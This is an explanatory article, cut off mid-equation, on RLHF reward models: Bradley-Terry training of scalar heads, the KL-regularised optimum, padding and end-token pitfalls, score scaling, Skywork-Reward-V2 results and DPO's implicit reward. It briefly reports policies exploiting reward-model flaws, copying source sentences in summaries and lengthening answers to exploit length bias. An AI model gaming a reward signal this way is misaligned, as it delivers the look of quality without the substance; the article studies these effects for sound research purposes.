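# Scalar reward models in RLHF, and whether reinforcement learning suits tasks that end after one response

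## From human comparisons to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its output, for goals that nobody can write as a formula. In the usual version, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any output, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the first model so that its outputs score well. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Developers now use it as one of several methods for training a language model further after its initial training on web text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts it alongside supervised training on example responses and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He thinks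 RLHF mostly teaches style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

### The probability of a response

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from the text so far. The last layer, the unembedding matrix, turns the hidden state into one unnormalised score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can take any value. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

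Real vocabularies are much larger. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) starts from a version of GPT-2 with hidden states of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so every step yields 50,257 logits. To write a response, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until it draws an end token or reaches a length limit.

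The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, and y₁, y₂ and so on for its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The product of several hundred such factors is tiny, so in practice people add their logarithms instead. If a response has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is 0.1 and its log-probability is (−0.69) + (−1.61) = −2.30.

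A language model is already a probability distribution over complete responses. One can sample a response from it or compute the probability of a response that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible action a probability is called a policy, which is why the language model being trained is usually written as π.

### The pipeline

Most later work starts from the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors.

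The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these demonstrations raised the probability of each demonstrated token given the ones before it. The resulting model can follow instructions tolerably well. One copy of it becomes the policy that reinforcement learning trains, and another stays frozen as the reference model, which is used to measure how far the policy has moved.

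Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, with most responses sampled from the supervised models. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, though the pairs from one ranking are far from independent. The labels are also noisy, since any two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people for absolute ratings instead, but found that people could not give consistent fine-grained numbers. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful for training as absolute ratings.

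The comparisons train the reward model, which scores a response to a prompt as the human judges would. OpenAI built it from the supervised model by replacing the unembedding matrix with a scalar head, a layer that outputs a single number. In a network the size of Ziegler's GPT-2, the scalar head turns 1,280 numbers into one score, whereas the unembedding matrix turns them into 50,257 logits. Training adjusts the network until the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer, under an assumption called the Bradley-Terry model. Training uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

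The last stage uses prompts without human labels, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. This stage saves labour because no person takes part. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million of these trials per training run, using reward models trained on 5,000 to 60,000 human labels. Developers can then collect fresh comparisons on the new policy's output and repeat the process.

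Training recipes have since grown. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe with about a million instruction examples and about as many preference pairs. He says that by 2026 leading commercial models go through many rounds of training, and that their developers do not publish the details.

### Robots and games before text

Reinforcement learning from preferences predates its use on language models. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, date it to two papers that introduced the idea independently in 2011; the name RLHF came a decade later. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, training simulated robots and Atari game players rather than language models. A contractor watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds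 long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The team used 700 such choices for each of eight robotics tasks. With about an hour of a person's time, they also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward function by hand.

These tasks are strongly sequential. After each action, the simulator computes what happens to the robot's body or the game screen, and the agent has to act again from the resulting state. The learned reward matched that structure by giving a number for each moment, and the sum of those numbers over a clip predicted the contractor's choice.

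Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019. They asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a story and trained a model on 5,000 of these choices. People preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% of comparisons when the aim was a positive tone and 86% when it was vivid description. The method worked less well for summarisation, where the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, apparently because labellers were using copying as a quick check on accuracy. The labellers preferred these summaries even to ones that people had written.

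Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summarisation with closer supervision of the labellers and 64,832 comparisons, mostly of summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. The researchers attribute about a third of the gap to length at the 6.7-billion-parameter size. InstructGPT then extended the task from summaries to whatever requests customers wrote.

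The robot experiments gave a reward at each step, whereas in the text experiments the reward model scores only the finished response and gives no reward for the intermediate tokens. Later work mostly took this change for granted. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) make the related complaint that the optimisation methods were carried over largely unchanged from control problems, where success is clearly defined, to language, where it often is not.

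### The objective and its exact solution

A policy trained only to maximise the score would do badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would be true even with a perfect reward model, and actual reward models are reliable only on text resembling their training data. Ziegler and colleagues note that maximising even a simple sentiment score without restraint would yield incoherent text.

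The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With π₀ for the reference model and r for the reward model's score, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over the same responses, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x). It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price of departure. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the term, to stop the policy collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep it near text that the reward model can judge. In Ziegler's story task it also did part of the labellers' work, since they judged only style and the penalty kept the continuations coherent and on topic.

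This problem has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it in the form that most people now use. Calling the best policy q,

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by the exponential of its reward over β, and normalise.

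Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which give 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48 before normalising. Dividing these by their total, 2.79, gives the fourth column. Halving β squares the multipliers, and C takes most of the probability. Doubling every reward has the same effect, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the division by Z.

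The exact solution, in the fourth column, has a higher average reward after subtracting the KL penalty than the obvious alternatives. Its reward is 1.35 and its penalty is 0.32, for a net of 1.03. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.70 with no penalty. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a recent version of it. Rearranging the formula for q gives r = β log(q/π₀) + β log Z. Put that in place of r in the objective, and the terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

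β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

for each prompt. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals q, so q is the unique best policy. Researchers in control theory knew this result well before anyone applied it to chatbots; *From r to Q* (2024) credits it to work from 2008 and 2018. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

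Under the formula, the policy can only reweight responses to which the reference model gives a nonzero probability. Within that limit, a modest reward advantage can overcome a large difference in probability. For a response to become as probable as one that the reference model rates a million times more probable, it needs a reward advantage of β times the natural logarithm of a million, or about 13.8β. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries and scaled rewards to a standard deviation of one, so the required advantage is about 1.4 standard deviations.

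Knowing the formula also doesn't provide a policy that can write text. Z is a sum over every possible response, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows more than 10¹¹² different continuations of 24 tokens. In a test case with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the exact solution by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. Their PPO-trained policy was still well short of the optimum after two million trials, though longer training closed most of the gap. For policies further from the reference model, the sampling required too much computation. Getting a network that writes text according to q therefore still requires training towards it. The usual reason for using reinforcement learning to do this is that choosing a token is a discrete step, so the training program cannot simply trace the score back through it to the weights, as it does in supervised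 learning.

### One choice or many

Reinforcement learning problems vary in difficulty. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a situation, makes one choice and immediately receives a reward. The episode then ends, and the choice does not affect which situation comes next.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem in which each action leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The learner then chooses another action in the new state, and it tries to maximize the total reward over the whole sequence.

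The simulated robots of 2017 were trained in an MDP. OpenAI, by contrast, described InstructGPT's setting as a bandit environment, which presents a prompt, takes in a response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. Lambert describes standard RLHF the same way, with the whole response as the action and no effect on the next prompt. Stiennon and colleagues, using nearly the same software, treated each token as a time step but still gave a reward only for the finished summary.

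That leaves two questions. The first is why the reward model gives only a single score. A person who prefers one summary to another usually has reasons, perhaps that it is more accurate or leaves less out. The reward model reduces them all to one number, although it began as a language model that could have put reasons into words. The second is why developers use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the summaries. No environment responds while that model writes, the score arrives once at the end, and the best policy has a known formula. Korbak and colleagues concluded from that formula that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem. Four years later, Lambert reported that it still does better than simpler methods, but admitted that its advantage is hard to quantify.

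## Fitting a reward model that outputs one number

A reward model learns from pairs of responses, but during reinforcement learning it evaluates one new response at a time, and the training algorithm must determine how strongly to encourage or discourage that response. One number per response is enough for both stages. The higher number identifies the preferred response in a pair, and the algorithm can use a single response's number to weight its update.

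A reward model that scores each response separately is more convenient than one that compares two responses and names the better one. Scoring 16 samples takes 16 judgements, whereas comparing every pair takes 120. Scores also show how much better one response is than another, which a bare verdict doesn't. In Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, Lambert calls these gradations a big advantage for reinforcement learning, though he expected models that judge in words to do just as well eventually.

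The language model that developers start from already outputs tens of thousands of numbers at every position, but those numbers answer a different question. After the last word of a summary, the logits show which tokens are likely to come next, perhaps the end token or a line break. A high logit for the end token means that text like this usually stops here, and a bad summary can stop as naturally as a good one. Nothing in next-token training ties any of the logits to the quality of what came before. (One can ask the model for a verdict and read the logit of "Yes", but that takes a further prompt.)

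The change to the network is small. The unembedding matrix has one row of weights per vocabulary token, and the dot product of a row with the hidden state gives that token's logit. A scalar head is a single row of the same length, trained to track quality instead of the likelihood of a token. According to Lambert, OpenAI's early verifiers for school mathematics kept the old output layer and learned only a gain and a bias to turn its logits into a score.

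### The Bradley-Terry loss

Bradley and Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item of strength p beats one of strength q with probability p/(p + q). An item of strength 3 would beat one of strength 1 three times in four. Since a network's output can be negative, reward models work with the logarithm of the strength, r, so that p = exp(r). For two responses a and b,

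P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(a)) gives

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Call the preferred response to prompt x y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice, averaged over the dataset:

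loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Here the features are the differences between the two hidden states, and the head supplies the weights. Unlike in ordinary logistic regression, training also adjusts the network that computes the features.

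Suppose the model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the other 0.3. The difference is 0.9, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of 1/(1 + 0.41) = 0.71, and the loss is −log 0.71 = 0.34. If the person had chosen the other response, the probability would have been 0.29 and the loss 1.24.

The update for this pair pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down, each with a force of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The force is 0.5 when the scores are equal, falls towards zero when the model is confident and correct, and approaches 1 when the model is confident and wrong. So *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast single-pass models, isn't quite right when it states that the force is largest for pairs with similar scores. A mislabelled pair that the model had ranked sensibly therefore exerts more force than almost any other, which matters when two labellers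 disagree on a quarter of comparisons.

The loss also lets us read the gap between two scores as the log odds that a person prefers the first response to the second. If 71 of 100 people prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 0.9, the natural logarithm of 71/29. But Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison. With one label, the loss on a pair taken alone keeps falling as the gap widens in favor of the preferred response, so only contrary labels on similar pairs limit the gap.

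### A score without a zero

| Scores | Difference | Probability of the person's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 101.2 and 100.3 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 2.4 and 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the loss, which depends only on their difference. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x) therefore leaves every probability and every loss unchanged, for any function c. Doubling the scores does change the loss, so the data provide some information about scale.

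A score of 2 on one prompt is therefore not evidence of a better answer than a score of 1 on another. Because one network scores every prompt, the offset it adds to each prompt's scores probably doesn't vary wildly, but the loss doesn't constrain it. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces downstream, instead of treating its raw scores as utilities. The offsets don't affect the exact solution for the best policy, because they cancel.

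In practice, a reward model's zero point can vary widely with the random seed used in training, while the distances between its scores stay much steadier. For *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation pipeline and trained each reward model from four seeds. At 2.8 billion parameters, the mean score on held-out summaries averaged 0.9 across the seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The spread of scores within each model averaged 1.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.2.

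### Learning from rankings

Labellers often see more than two responses. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four, and modelled the probability of each choice as a softmax over the four scores. With two responses, the softmax reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

A full ranking carries more information. The Plackett-Luce model treats it as a series of such choices, first of the best response from the whole list, then of the best from the remainder, and so on. If three responses score 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, the highest-scoring one comes first with probability 0.63, and the middle one then beats the last with probability 0.69. The full order therefore has a probability of 0.43. Lambert names the Starling models as an early example of training with this loss.

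OpenAI instead split InstructGPT's rankings into pairs. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model trained on the same text up to eight times in a single pass and overfitted before the pass ended. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. Each response then went through the network only once, which reduced computation, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a great deal.

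Some labellers also record how strongly they prefer a response. Meta used these ratings for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that stronger preferences require a wider gap between scores. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale. He also says that none of the many modifications to the loss has become standard practice.

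### Building the scorer

OpenAI's teams started their reward models from slightly different networks. Ziegler and colleagues added the scalar head to the original language model. Each of the 19 times they retrained on new labels, they started again from that model with a new random head. Stiennon's team and the InstructGPT team started from their own supervised models. Recent open recipes tend to start from another developer's instruction-tuned model. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) adds a linear layer to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

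The reward model doesn't have to be the same size as the policy. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every InstructGPT policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters. It did so to save computation and because it had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

For Stiennon's 6.7-billion-parameter network, the new head has 4,096 weights and usually a bias. The paper draws the initial weights at random from N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the length of the hidden state. Huang and colleagues found 1/√(d + 1) in OpenAI's code and call the paper's version a typo, but the two agree if the paper gives a variance and the code a standard deviation. Someone who used the paper's figure as a standard deviation would start with weights 64 times too small.

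The head's random starting values noticeably affect the reward model, even though the head is a tiny part of the network. Stiennon's team tried 3 to 10 seeds for its reward models and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons, because the head's starting values and the order of the data both affected the result. Results from a single seed may therefore be partly due to luck.

### Reading the right position

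Only the hidden state at the end reflects the whole response, so the standard implementation reads the score at the end token. The loss applies there and nowhere else. (Other methods train scores at intermediate tokens.)

Reading the head's output at the wrong position gives a plausible number and no error message. Huang and colleagues print the output along one Reddit summary. It is −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 a few tokens later, −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the closing question mark, and 0.65 at the end token, which is the only valid position. The outputs before the end token were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined, so a batch of unusually low scores is one sign of this mistake.

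Cutting a response short causes similar trouble. The article in Interconnects gives scores from a public reward model for growing fragments of a sentence. "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scores 2.38. Adding "like" lowers the score to 1.18, and the complete question scores 1.30, still below the first fragment.

Padding is a common cause of reading the score at the wrong position. Software processes responses in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. Huang's code finds the end token by locating the first padding token and stepping back one place. Many projects use the end token itself as padding, which would make this search land one token early, at 0.24 instead of 0.65 in the example. Supervised training ignores padding, so with this choice the model also never learns to produce the end token and often keeps writing without stopping. Huang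 and colleagues recommend a separate padding token for this reason.

Another shortcut, used in Lambert's example code, counts the real tokens and reads the score at the position with that number. This is correct when the padding follows the text. But during reinforcement learning, the software usually puts padding first so that generation can continue from the end of the prompt, and the position would then be too early by the number of padding tokens. This fault would not show up on the reward model's held-out pairs, only once the policy starts training. Moving the padding is harmless if the code accounts for it. In Huang's largest model, the move shifted the average score by about 0.0005.

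A response that hits the length limit has no end token, so its score is undefined. Huang and colleagues give it a fixed reward of −1, following what they believe OpenAI did. This also encourages the policy to finish within the limit, but only if ordinary complete responses score above −1, which depends on where the reward scale's zero is set. One complete summary from their supervised model scored −3.42, lower than the −1 an unfinished summary would receive.

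### Setting the zero and the scale

Developers therefore set the zero point by hand after training. Like OpenAI, Huang's team centred the scores on human-written responses. They scored every reference summary in the supervised dataset and set the head's bias so that their mean score was zero. This shifts every score by the same constant, so any differences between prompts remain.

Ziegler and colleagues went further and rescaled the scores to a variance of one on samples from the original language model. They retrained the reward model repeatedly while the policy was learning, so a change of scale between versions would have altered the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward during training. After this rescaling, the difference between two scores no longer directly gives the log odds that one response is preferred to the other.

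Scale also varies between models. The standard deviation of Huang's scores ranged from 1.4 to 1.9 across three model sizes, so the same β would restrain those policies to different degrees. If a policy moves unexpectedly far from the reference model, or hardly moves at all, at a β that worked before, a difference in scale may be the cause. The random seed can also be the cause, since Ziegler and colleagues sometimes got quite different KL values from different seeds at the same β. In some experiments they adjusted β during training to keep the KL near a target.

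### Overfitting and length

Nearly every recipe trains the reward model for a single pass over the comparisons. Ziegler and Stiennon's teams did so, and Lambert describes it as the most common practice. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports trying longer schedules with its 72-billion-parameter model and getting the best results from one pass. The form of the loss partly explains this, because on a second pass the network can lower it by memorising individual pairs and widening the gaps between their scores, including pairs that were mislabelled. Accuracy on the training pairs then keeps rising while accuracy on held-out pairs stalls or falls. The held-out loss may rise earlier, because the model has become confident in its errors.

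Held-out accuracy is modest even for a well-trained model. OpenAI divided its InstructGPT labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% in the group left out, which is about how often labellers agreed with one another. In Huang's replication, held-out accuracy rose from 63% at 1 billion parameters to 69% at 6.9 billion. That was a harder test, with 241 different pairings of text sources, compared with 47 in the training data. On one batch of labels, the smallest model scored 51%, which is about chance.

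Calibration is a separate check. If a reward model is calibrated, people will prefer the higher-scoring response in about 71% of pairs with a score gap of 0.9. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the gap, as it should, but did not closely match the predicted probabilities.

Length bias can survive all of these tests, because it may help the model predict the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the bias to longer responses being more likely to contain whatever the labeller wanted. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives a more general explanation, which is that a label records which response won but not why, so the model has to infer the reason from patterns across similar pairs and tends to rely on surface features. In the summarisation data, the median preferred response is 32 tokens long and the median rejected one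 is 30. That difference is small, but a policy that trains against the score for a million episodes has many opportunities to exploit it.

A reward model has length bias when it scores longer responses to the same prompt higher even though they add nothing useful. The policy's answers then get longer over training, though some of the added length may be real improvement. Even with length controlled for, people preferred the summaries of Stiennon's 6.7-billion-parameter model to human-written ones about 65% of the time. A length penalty counteracts the bias directly but risks penalising answers that need to be long. Centring the scores cannot help because it subtracts the same amount from the long response and the short one.

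### Recent scalar models

The loss and the head have hardly changed since 2020, and the largest recent changes are in the data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after checking them. InstructGPT's reward model, by comparison, learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts. The Skywork team trained eight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. They found no difference in final performance between batches of 256 and 10,240 pairs, but the larger batches took about 35% less computation.

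Human annotators checked the first pairs with the help of search engines and language models. The team then trained a reward model on these early labels and looked at where it made mistakes. Language models labelled more pairs like the ones it got wrong, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the process became fully automatic. The main automatic filter kept a pair if the current reward model agreed with its label, and otherwise sent it to the language-model judges. This filter could entrench the reward model's existing biases. The team also used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, as a check.

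The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks. It also shows accuracy on the hard cases in one of them, RM-Bench. In these cases, the worse response has the more attractive style.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, the previous version | 8B | 69.1 | 49.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1, the best earlier open model | 70B | 73.8 | 54.0 |
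| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 1.7B | 75.2 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 8B | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 85.8 | 86.5 |

The most informative comparison is between the two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1. Both start from the same 8-billion-parameter network and output a single number, yet the newer one scores almost 17 points higher on average. On the hard style cases, the older model scores at chance and the newer one scores 86.5%. Much of the apparent weakness of scalar scoring on these tests therefore came from the training data. The starting network also matters. Llama 3.1 scores 6.5 points higher than Qwen3 at the same size and on the same data, and it isn't clear why.

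In an experiment with an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the small dataset the team had started with. Training on 290,000 checked pairs, only 1.8% of that version, beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Filtering by language models without human examples added 0.1 points, which could be noise. Human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, and annotators with the full set of instructions and tools added 3.2.

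Changing the loss had no comparable effect. Liu and colleagues compared several public reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The original Skywork model had the best average score, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. They caution that the comparison covers only one family of models.

The developers ran these evaluations themselves. Most test whether a reward model picks the better response from a fixed set. A model's accuracy on such tests may not predict how well a policy trains against it. Liu and colleagues found that raising a model's score on RewardBench, the oldest of the seven benchmarks, from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve its results on the other six.

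The scalar models also trail on questions that require reasoning. On JudgeBench, which draws its pairs from difficult problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, the Llama-based scalar model scored 80.0. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before judging, scored 86.2. The scalar model did better on knowledge questions, 76.6 to 67.5, but worse on coding, 78.6 to 100.

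## Using the log-probability of a response as its reward

A language model already assigns a log-probability to every response, which could serve as the reward without a scalar head. But log-probability measures how expected a text is, which doesn't always match how good it is. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model that predicts web text accurately may give the misconception about as much probability as the truth, though nobody wants it to assert the misconception half the time.

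Log-probability also falls with length, because every extra token adds a negative number. If each token has a probability of 0.5, it lowers the total by 0.69, so a 32-token summary scores 1.4 lower than a 30-token one. In OpenAI's summarisation data, the median length was 32 tokens for preferred responses and 30 for rejected ones, so the penalty would tend to favour the rejected responses. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the penalty but still favours predictable text, such as stock phrases and repetition.

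The log-probability of a response also depends partly on how common its phrasing is. If a model assigns 80% probability to answering yes, that 80% is divided among "Yes", "Certainly", "That's right" and many other phrasings.

### The implicit reward

Comparing a response's log-probability under two models removes much of this, because a phrase that is common under both gets no extra reward. The table uses the earlier example, with three possible responses and β = 1.

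| Response | Reward | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, best policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.69 | −1.72 | −1.03 |
| B | 1 | −1.20 | −1.23 | −0.03 |
| C | 2 | −1.61 | −0.64 | 0.97 |

The reference model's log-probabilities rank the responses in the reverse order of their rewards. The best policy's log-probabilities rank them correctly, but with gaps of 0.49 and 0.59 where the rewards are 1 apart. Each difference in the last column equals the original reward minus 1.03.

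This follows from the exact solution for the best policy q, rearranged as before:

r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the 1.03 in the example. Z is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses:

P(a beats b) = σ(β log(q(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) − β log(q(b | x)/π₀(b | x)))

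Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the policy being trained, π, in place of q and fits this probability to people's choices. Its loss is

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)))

This is the loss from the previous section with the implicit reward in place of the scalar head's output. Training therefore produces a policy and a reward model in the same weights.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the log-probabilities are as follows.

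| Response | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −60 | −55 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rejected | −50 | −54 | −4 | −0.4 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.9, as the scores did in the scalar example, so the loss is again 0.34. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the raw log-probabilities don't, because the policy would still write the rejected response 2.7 times as often as the preferred one. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, it would be the same if the policy's log-probabilities were −62 and −61, with both responses less probable than under the reference model.

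At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted as in scalar training, then multiplied by β, which gives 0.1 × 0.29 = 0.029 in the example. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate.

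They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written as an implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. So in principle the implicit reward can express any preference that a scalar head can. The proof doesn't cover what either one learns from a limited number of comparisons.

### Does a scorer have to be able to write?

The two kinds of reward model learn different things. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both on the same preference datasets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the scalar head was more accurate in only 52% of experiments. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

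The gap affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new responses from a 2-billion-parameter model, then trained that model further on the labels. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark was 13.9% with the scalar head's labels and 11.1% with the implicit reward's. However, the scalar heads were trained for one pass over the data, while the DPO models were trained for two passes at a lower learning rate.

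Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause with tighter controls. The reward models in each pair differed only in the formula for the reward. They had the same starting network, data, loss, learning rate and number of passes over the data, and reached about the same training loss.

They first examined an explanation that other researchers had suggested. Raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability relative to the reference model, so an implicit reward model seems to need to learn to write good answers. A scalar head only has to recognise them, which is much easier for many problems.

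The explanation fails because the implicit reward depends on relative changes in probability. If a model gives correct answers a total probability of one in a million, raising that to 2.7 in a million can be enough to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one. In general, a model can score all correct answers higher by a margin δ while their total probability grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). This bound keeps the growth small only when the margin is small. With β = 0.01, the value Razin and colleagues used, a margin of 0.01 allows a factor of 2.7, but a margin of 1 allows a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

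Their experiment is therefore more convincing than the bound. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The team trained billion-parameter models on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the scalar head 98.0%. When the team sampled one route per network from the implicit reward models, none were valid, even on the training networks.

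### Why the choice of words matters

Razin and colleagues then worked out how training on one comparison changes the score of a response the model hasn't seen. They assumed that the hidden states stay fixed, so training changes only the scalar head in one model and the unembedding matrix in the other.

Write h(x, y) for the hidden state at the end of response y. After a small update on a pair (y⁺, y⁻), the scalar head's score for a new response y′ to a prompt x′ changes by

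η · g · ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

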